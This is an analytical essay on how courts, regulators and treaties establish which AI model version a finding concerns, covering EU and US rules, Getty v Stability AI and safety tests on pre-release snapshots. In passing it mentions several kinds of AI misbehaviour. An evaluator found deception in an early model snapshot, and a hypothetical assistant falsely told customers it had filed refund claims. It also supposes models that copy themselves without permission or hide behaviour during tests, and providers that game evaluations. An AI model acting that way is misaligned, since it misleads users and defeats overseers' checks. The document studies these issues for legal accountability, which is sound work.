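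This test does not depend on compute. Suppose a company edits the system prompt of a high-risk recruitment tool so that it starts to decide whom to dismiss, when before it ranked applicants. The edit changes no weights, but it could be a substantial modification. The system would then need a new assessment, even though the underlying general-purpose model could remain the same model in law. Months of further training might not be a substantial modification if the provider had planned for the training and the system still complied.

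Under California's SB 53, an update can impose a new duty on the original developer, which must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including the compute for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law sets no numerical test, so a developer could choose a lenient criterion, though it would be public. In a dispute, the framework in force on the day of the update may therefore matter as much as the model's weights.

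The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 extended to models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Distillation is difficult for any rule about versions because the new model can copy the old one's behaviour while having entirely different weights. A descent test that compares weights may therefore find no relationship.

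### When a product has to be defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones.

A court applying the Directive has to consider what safety people were entitled to expect, and when. Under Article 7, the relevant time is normally when the manufacturer placed the product on the market or, if the manufacturer keeps control after that, when the product leaves its control. A company that hosts an assistant and can update it at will arguably never gives up control, in which case the February release would be only the beginning of the relevant period.

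Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they placed the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. So a provider could not defeat a claim by proving that its February weights were safe and that a March update caused the harm. Weights that a customer buys, downloads and runs alone are different, because the developer may have no way to update them.

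An update may also change which directive applies. Under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as newly made available at the time of the modification, even if the manufacturer modifies it through a software update. A substantial update in 2027 could therefore bring an assistant released in 2025 under the new rules.

Customers who only lost money on refunds would probably have no claim under either directive. The new directive compensates people for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss. A claim would be more likely if an assistant gave a patient a dangerous dose.

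### Getty Images v Stability AI

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court decided claims about many versions of one AI product. Getty, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Some of the generated images contained distorted copies of Getty and iStock watermarks, which Getty argued infringed its trade marks.

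| Version | First release | Origin | Outcome of the trade mark claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 to v1.4 | August 2022 | First public versions | Infringed the iStock marks, through Stability's own services only |
| v2.0 and v2.1 | November and December 2022 | v2.0 came from a fresh training run, and v2.1 developed it further | Infringed the Getty Images marks |
| SD XL | April 2023 | A later series for larger images | No infringement |
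| v1.6 | November 2023 | Uses SD XL's architecture | No infringement |

The version numbers are a poor guide to how the models are related. Version 1.6 shares its architecture with SD XL, although its number suggests a successor to 1.4. The Commission's approach would probably treat v2.0 and v2.1 as one model, since v2.1 continued from v2.0. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith instead asked, for each group of versions, whether at least one real user in the UK had probably generated each watermark.

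Because testing every sub-version through every means of access would have been expensive, a court order let a few stand for the rest: v1.1 to v1.4, v2.1 and SD XL 1.0 as downloads, and v1.6 through Stability's website DreamStudio. The parties to an interpretability dispute could agree on a similar list, but a sample does not always support conclusions about the whole group. On another issue, the judge refused to assume that a whole group of photographers had signed their licences because one had.

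Getty asked the judge to infer that the later versions produced watermarks because the earlier ones did. She declined for three reasons. Stability's internal messages showed staff had removed watermarked images from the training data before releasing SD XL. Nobody seemed to have found watermarks in ordinary use of the later versions, although Reddit users had discussed them in earlier ones. And an expert witness thought the filtering must have improved. Getty's experiments did produce one watermarked image with SD XL and three with v1.6, but she considered the prompts contrived and unrepresentative.

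Evidence from before a release was a particular problem. Getty relied on a watermarked picture of a musician that SD XL produced during development. The judge ruled that the picture "cannot be attributed to the model weights for SD XL after release". A former Stability engineer also testified that watermarks had been too common in SD XL, but nobody asked him whether he meant before or after release, and the judge concluded that he probably meant before.

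An expert who finds a deception feature in a pre-release checkpoint could face the same difficulty, even if the released weights are closely related.

The judge could sometimes work out the version from a date. An email about watermarks on DreamStudio could refer only to v1.x and v2.0, because no other versions were running there at the time. For other images she had no indication of the version, and some came from websites unconnected with Stability.

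Responsibility depended on who provided the model as well as which weights it used. The judge held Stability liable for infringing images made with v1.x on Stability's own services, but not for images people made with copies of v1.x that an academic group had published on the group's own pages. Two copies with identical hashes can therefore have different legal consequences.

By the end of the trial, the current versions mattered mainly because they no longer produced the outputs Getty had complained about. Getty had dropped a claim about generated images that copied its photographs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The judge called her trade mark findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". She refused additional damages partly because she could not find that the infringement had continued beyond the v2 versions.

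Getty's other main claim was that the weights themselves were an infringing copy of its photographs, and that Stability had imported that copy into the UK. The judge rejected this claim because the model does not store the photographs. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, she allowed Getty to appeal on this point but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

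Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that even a victory for Getty might cover only the downloadable model. The weights of the web version stay on servers abroad, so Stability presumably never imported them.

Courts tied findings to software versions before they dealt with AI models. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted, subject to conditions, that a police breath-testing machine was reliable when it ran a particular firmware version. The court also ordered changes to the software. A court that accepts an interpretability finding could similarly name the checkpoint and serving configuration the finding applies to.

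### Safety tests on earlier snapshots

When developers release a large model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's tests and risks. Some of those tests may have been run on an earlier checkpoint, often called a snapshot.

OpenAI's system card for o1, from December 2024, distinguishes two versions of the model. Outside testers and OpenAI's catastrophic risk team examined a near-final checkpoint, while several other safety tests used the version that OpenAI released on December 5. OpenAI considered the earlier results still applicable because, it said, the base model was the same and the later changes had improved how well the model followed formats and instructions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in a post titled *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

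Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much deceptive behaviour in an early snapshot that it advised against releasing that snapshot. Anthropic said in the card that it had since largely fixed the underlying fault. A claimant who quoted Apollo's finding against the released model would have the same problem as Getty had with its picture of the musician. The finding is strong evidence that Anthropic knew about the risk, but much weaker evidence of how the released weights behave.

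Developers have practical reasons to test an early snapshot of the model. Outside testers may need weeks, training often continues until shortly before release, and developers need time to fix any problems the tests find. But the results may not hold for the final version, because the last changes before release often aim to alter the model's behaviour, which is what the safety tests measure.

A better card would give the hash of every checkpoint tested and describe what changed afterwards. The developer could also repeat a sample of the tests on the released weights at the precision its servers use. If the results matched the earlier ones, a court would have some reason to rely on the tests that weren't repeated. At present, a regulator that suspects a card is misleading may have to obtain two sets of weights to check.

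### A red line in a treaty

Suppose a treaty bans its parties from developing or deploying a model that copies itself to other computers without permission, and inspectors catch one checkpoint doing so. The treaty could limit the breach to that checkpoint or extend it to every version descended from the same pre-training run.

Tying the breach to one checkpoint keeps the accusation precise. Inspectors can identify the file by its hash, repeat the test on it and confirm that the party has withdrawn that file. Versions without the fault remain legal, so the party has a reason to repair the model.

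A rule that identifies a model by its hash would be easy to evade, because one more training step changes the hash but barely changes the model's behaviour. A party could deploy a new checkpoint every day and tell inspectors each time that the disputed one no longer exists. It would also have a motive to delete old checkpoints quickly, since each one could become evidence of a separate breach.

A family rule prevents this kind of evasion because inspectors can examine other models in the family if the original checkpoint is gone, and the party cannot end the case with a trivial update. The Commission's lifecycle rule could be a starting point for defining the family.

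The drawback is that a family can contain very different models. A rival state could use one abandoned research checkpoint to condemn a whole product line, including versions the developer had fixed. If fixed versions stay illegal, the developer gains little by fixing them. Parties would also have reason to hide a model's ancestry or distil the model into a network with new weights.

Openly published models make family rules harder still. Companies in many countries may fine-tune the same weights, and one of them could create the forbidden behaviour. A treaty would have to specify whether the original developer's country would then be in breach. Developers also merge the weights of several models, so a single checkpoint can belong to two families.

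A numerical threshold such as the Commission's one third could lead to a dispute, because outsiders would depend on the developer's own compute figures. A similar dispute arose over the SALT II arms control treaty of 1979, which allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. Under the treaty, a change of more than 5% in certain measurements could make an old type count as new. When the Soviet Union tested the SS-25, it described the missile as a modernized SS-13. The United States considered it a forbidden second new type, and the two governments disagreed about how the missiles' throw-weights (roughly, the payloads they could carry) compared.

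The Chemical Weapons Convention relies less on lists. Its schedules name some families of chemicals, such as a group of compounds related to sarin, but the Convention also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. The Novichok nerve agents were not in the schedules when an attacker used one in Salisbury in 2018, but the attack was still illegal. The parties added them the following year.

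An AI treaty could likewise ban the behaviour in any model, regardless of which model it was derived from. Inspectors would record each breach against a particular checkpoint and period, as the judge did in the Getty case. The finding would give them the right to inspect the rest of the model family, and perhaps to suspend its use until each version passed a test.

How well this works depends on the test. It seems adequate for a fault caused by the system prompt, which inspectors can read and compare. It is riskier for a behaviour that a model could hide during testing. For the most dangerous capabilities, the parties might reasonably prefer to ban the whole family, even if that includes some harmless versions.

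## How an adjudicator decides whether identity has been shown

Once the parties know which version a claim concerns, a judge or regulator has to decide whether the expert examined that version. The evidence will usually be incomplete, although a regulator with strong enough powers can collect some of what is missing itself.

### Powers to obtain the model

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the provider's compliance if the information it has gathered is not enough. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can then request access to the model, stating its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Those fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

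Under Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, such a request can include every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

| Access that Article 2 allows | Use in an identity dispute |
|---|---|
| The model's API | Comparing the service with a reference over time |
| Source code | Finding routing rules, conversation templates and conversion programs |
| Weights | Hashing, replay and analysis |
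| Hosting infrastructure | Checking which files the production servers load, and searching for old deployment records |
| The system's state during an interaction | Recording activations, or changing them to test causes |

The article does not mention activations, but the power to "inspect and modify the system state" seems to cover both probes and activation patching.

These powers are better suited to establishing what a provider runs now than what it ran in the past. An inspection of the servers in June shows only what they run in June, although a request could arguably extend to an archived March checkpoint, because the Commission treats every version from one pre-training run as the same model. A consumer regulator with complaints about refunds could not use Article 2, because the powers belong to the Commission.

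### Turning off the provider's logs

The Commission may switch off logging of its own access only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the test conversations might train its model to pass the tests, or recognise the evaluators and send their requests to a better-behaved model.

The missing log could later hurt either side. Suppose the Commission's expert patches activations on the provider's servers and reports that the assistant represented its refund assurances as false. If the provider objects that the expert left a patch active during the final test, the expert can answer only with personal notes. If the Commission instead accuses the provider of loading a substitute model for the evaluation, the provider may lack the log that would have disproved the accusation.

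The provider may not be able to read the expert's notes either. Under Article 8, it can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings, and even then it cannot see the Commission's internal documents. It is entitled to any document that the findings mention, with confidential parts redacted. If the Commission relies on a custody record, it should therefore mention the record in its findings. The provider may have as few as 21 days to respond, which is little time to repeat an interpretability analysis.

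A sealed log held by a neutral custodian could solve much of this problem. For each action, the servers would record the time, the hash of the loaded weights, any change to the model's internal state, and a hash of the test conversation mixed with a random value. They would encrypt the entries so that only the custodian could read them. They would also link the entries in a hash chain and send the latest hash to both sides every hour, so that neither side could alter old entries unnoticed. Either side could ask a judge to have the log opened.

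The regulation neither requires nor forbids such a log. The Commission could make one a condition of access in its decision. Both sides would have to inspect the logging software and run it where the provider's engineers could not read entries before they were encrypted, perhaps in an enclave.

### Signatures on evidence sent to the Commission

Article 14 requires a qualified electronic signature, the strictest kind in EU law, on documents sent to the Commission digitally. An approved service first checks the signer's identity, and the signature then has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, it treats the document as not received but gives the sender a chance to fix the problem.

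A qualified signature, like any other, does not prove that a file ran in March. If the Commission examines the weights on the provider's own machines, nobody sends them, so the signature may not cover them at all. The Commission could ask the provider for a short signed document listing each file's hash and the dates it was in service. A named person would then have vouched for the list, and the AI Act allows fines for false information in reply to a formal request.

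### What a US court requires

Under Rule 901(a), a US federal judge would ask only whether a jury could reasonably find that the examined copy is probably what the regulator claims. This threshold is lower than the one for most other questions of admissibility, where the judge must personally find the fact more likely than not (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

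Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate evidence by describing a process or system and showing that its results are accurate (U.S. Code, 2011). A replay is arguably such a process. The expert would explain how it works and report how often it accepts the wrong weights or rejects the right ones.

Courts seldom discuss this rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, found 19 federal opinions on it between January 2020 and April 2026. Thirteen also mentioned a simpler method, testimony from a witness who knows the item. For a model, that could be the engineer who deployed the March weights. Some courts were strict about accuracy. A court in Mississippi held that data from a UPS truck was not self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that recorded it.

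Certificates can replace some live witnesses under two rules that took effect in December 2017. Rule 902(14) covers copied data. In the usual certificate, a qualified person states that they compared the hashes of the original and the copy and found them identical. Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates, such as a server's log of the weights it loaded. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object.

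*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) describes an example in which a technician in San Diego copies a suspect's phone and a colleague in Atlanta analyses the copy. With a certificate for the copying, only the colleague has to testify. The article adds that in a criminal case, a statement that interprets the result may still require a live witness. An expert's explanation of a probe reading would be such a statement.

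A certificate proves very little about where the data came from. According to the official note in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a defendant can accept that a copy of a hard drive is exact and still deny having put the files on the drive. Likewise, a hash certificate for the June weights would show that the expert analysed the file the provider handed over, but not that the provider used that file to serve customers in March.

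Courts will probably accept familiar techniques more readily than new ones. In an undergraduate thesis, *Establishing a Legally Defensible Blockchain Chain of Custody Technical Framework*, Robertson (2025) argues that custody systems built from established tools such as SHA-256 carry little legal risk, while novel cryptography needs expert testimony that a court might reject. By that reasoning, a hash comparison should be easy to admit, while a replay score or a zero-knowledge proof would need an expert to defend it.

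### Gaps in custody

A gap in the custody record does not usually keep evidence out of court. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the prosecution could not rely on laboratory certificates alone to prove that a substance was cocaine. But it said in a footnote that not everyone who handled a sample has to testify, and it quoted an appeals court's view, from *United States v. Lott*, that gaps in the chain "normally go to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility". This means the jury usually hears the evidence and decides how far to trust it.

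Somebody could swap a model's weights file during a one-hour gap in custody without leaving a trace. But if a reliable hash from before the gap matches the file afterwards, the gap hardly matters. A judge should therefore ask whether a gap came before or after the first trustworthy hash.

Identity could come up again under Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. The party offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliably applies the method to the facts of the case. A judge could reasonably exclude a flawless analysis of the April weights from a case about events in March. Identity would then have to meet Rule 702's stricter standard, even if the file had already satisfied Rule 901.

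### Why proposed Rule 707 hardly affects identity

Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It concerns whether the output is reliable, not which model produced it, and an expert would normally present an interpretability finding. The rule might matter if a party offered an automated fingerprint classifier's result without an expert. The current draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which seems to include such a classifier but not a hash comparison.

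The rule also may never take effect, and the Texas Law Review essay gives December 2029 as the earliest possible date. Furman reports that the advisory committee revised the draft in May 2026 and decided to study it further. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

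### When the weights or logs are gone

In US civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with lost electronic information. It applies only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable.
- The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps.
- Nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery.

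If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. It can impose harsher penalties only if it finds that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it. The court can then presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party. Gross negligence is not enough, so the publishers who accuse OpenAI of destroying logs may have to prove intent to obtain these penalties.

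In the refund dispute, whether Rule 37(e) applies would depend largely on when the provider overwrote the March weights. If it did so in April, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, the rule would not apply. The rule also would not apply if the provider had deleted an 8-bit file but kept the 16-bit master and a complete conversion recipe, because the expert could rebuild the file. The April weights, however, would not replace the March ones.

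Suppose instead that the provider carelessly deleted the March weights after receiving a letter from the regulator's lawyers. The judge could let the regulator tell the jury about the deletion. But the judge should probably still let the provider argue that the expert examined the wrong model. Identity may well be the provider's central defence, and under the official note to the rule, judges should not take away a party's central defence without proof of intent. If the weights still exist and the provider defies an order to produce them, the judge has more freedom and can treat the disputed fact as established under Rule 37(b).

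International courts have weaker powers to obtain evidence, since they cannot search a state's computers. In the *Corfu Channel* case, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because that control could prevent Britain from obtaining direct proof, Britain could rely more freely on inferences from circumstantial evidence, provided they left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Britain had refused to produce some naval orders, but the Court did not hold this against it.

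A state that controls the only data centre running a disputed model is in a similar position to Albania in the Corfu Channel case. Inspectors might have to rely on users' transcripts, network records and the timing of deletions.

The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many tribunals use, allow arbitrators to draw a more direct inference. If a party disobeys an order to produce a document and gives no satisfactory explanation, they may infer that the document is unfavourable to that party. Tribunals generally expect the party that wants the inference to have produced its own evidence first. They also consider whether the other side had access to the document and whether the inference fits the rest of the record. An AI treaty could adopt similar conditions, but it would also need a duty to keep old weights, because otherwise a state could explain any deletion as routine.

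A court may presume that the March weights would have harmed the provider's case, but the activations are still missing, so an expert cannot run a probe. The presumption then takes the place of interpretability evidence.

### A scale for findings of identity

Dehghantanha and Homayoun base their confidence grades on the investigator's access. Access alone is a poor guide to identity, because the provider has the most access and often the strongest motive to mislead. The scale below instead grades evidence by how hard it would be to fake once a dispute has begun.

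| Finding | Typical evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Attestation reports from the time cover the weights and settings, are tied to the disputed answers, and match the hash of the examined copy | Somebody broke the enclave or stole its signing keys |
| Strongly supported | The provider deposited a hash before the incident, the examined copy matches it, and the disputed conversations replay well | A router sent some messages to another model |
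| Probable | No early hash exists, but a replay fits one archived checkpoint clearly better than all other candidates | The archive is incomplete, or somebody altered the log |
| Related | Behavioural tests or a comparison of weights show common descent | The examined copy is a different version from the same family |
| Asserted | The provider names the version or vouches for the file | The provider is mistaken or lying |

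An adjudicator should grade the weights and the input separately. If the weights are "established" but only the provider's word supports the March system prompt, the regenerated activations rate no higher than "asserted".

A short calculation shows why a good replay without an early hash is only "probable". Let *s* be the chance that the right weights pass the replay test and *f* the chance that the wrong weights pass when the log is honest. Let *a* be the chance that a provider handing over the wrong weights would also have altered the log to fit them. A pass then changes the odds as follows:

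$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{s}{a + (1-a)f}$$

Suppose the adjudicator starts with even odds, *s* is 95% and *f* is 5%. If the log is certainly genuine, a pass raises the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. If *a* is 20%, wrong weights pass 24% of the time, and a pass raises the odds only to about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. With *a* still at 20%, even an error-free replay test would raise the probability to only 83%. Depositing a hash of the log with an outsider in March would therefore help more than improving the test.

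The required strength of the finding should depend on the decision. In an emergency, Article 5 of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, one that looks justified at first sight. A "probable" match seems sufficient for that. A large fine is harder to justify on a log that the provider might have altered or that a regulator's critics could call incomplete.

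### The refund dispute with different evidence

Suppose the expert's probe fires on 80% of the refund assurances. What an adjudicator can conclude from this about the March assistant depends on the evidence that the expert probed the same model.

If customers saved attestation reports that cover the weights and system prompt, the adjudicator can accept that the expert examined the right model and focus on whether the probe is reliable. If the provider deposited a manifest in February and the conversations replay well, the result is good evidence about the assistant as a whole. One customer's claim would also need a record of which model answered that customer.

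The provider may instead have an archive of undated checkpoints, one of which fits the March conversations much better than the others. The adjudicator could then find that this checkpoint probably ran in March, which may be enough in a civil case. The provider should have a chance to explain the result, for example by producing a checkpoint that fits better.

If only the April weights survive, the result could support an order to fix the current assistant, but it is weak evidence about March. The regulator might still win without any interpretability evidence. The transcripts show that the assistant told customers it had filed claims when it had not, and many consumer protection laws do not require proof that a company meant to deceive.

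If the only evidence of identity is the provider's word, the value of that word depends on which side the result helps. Suppose a provider ordered to produce "the March weights" hands over a file, and the expert's probe finds something that hurts the provider's case. The provider would struggle to claim that the expert examined the wrong model, because that would mean it had disobeyed the order. US courts often treat a party's production of a document as evidence, against that party, that the document is authentic. If the probe had found nothing, the provider's assurance would be worth much less, because the provider chose the file.

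### Who should have to prove identity

The main argument for placing the burden on the provider is that the provider controls the records. It can easily hash its weights and log its deployments, while an outsider may be unable to reconstruct those records at all. If missing records always count against the regulator, a provider has a reason to keep as few as possible.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court must similarly presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The defendant can rebut this presumption.

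However, a provider may have lost records innocently. Data protection law may have required it to delete conversations, or the regulator may have waited until the logs expired. Some companies, such as those that resell access to another company's model, never had the records. A developer could also be blamed for the output of a reseller that had secretly substituted a cheaper model. In cases that could lead to heavy fines, a presumption of identity might conflict with the presumption of innocence. Presuming identity would also give providers a reason to store more of their users' conversations.

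A draft US rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), suggests a compromise. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a party alleging AI fabrication would first have to make a threshold showing. The party offering the evidence would then have to prove that it was probably authentic, not just offer enough for a jury to believe it. The draft does not cover model identity, but a court could use the same two steps. A provider that says the expert examined the wrong model would have to point to specific evidence, such as a hash mismatch or a deployment record, much as an athlete in a doping case has to identify a relevant departure from the rules. The regulator would then have to prove that the expert more likely than not examined the right model.

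This works only if the provider has to disclose its records before it objects. Otherwise it could reveal the one log entry that helps it and withhold the rest. A fair rule would probably leave the final burden of proof with the regulator but require the provider to produce every deployment record it has and explain any gaps. The adjudicator could draw an adverse inference if the provider withheld records or deliberately destroyed records it had a duty to keep. If the provider lawfully deleted the records before anyone complained, the regulator would have to prove identity without them.
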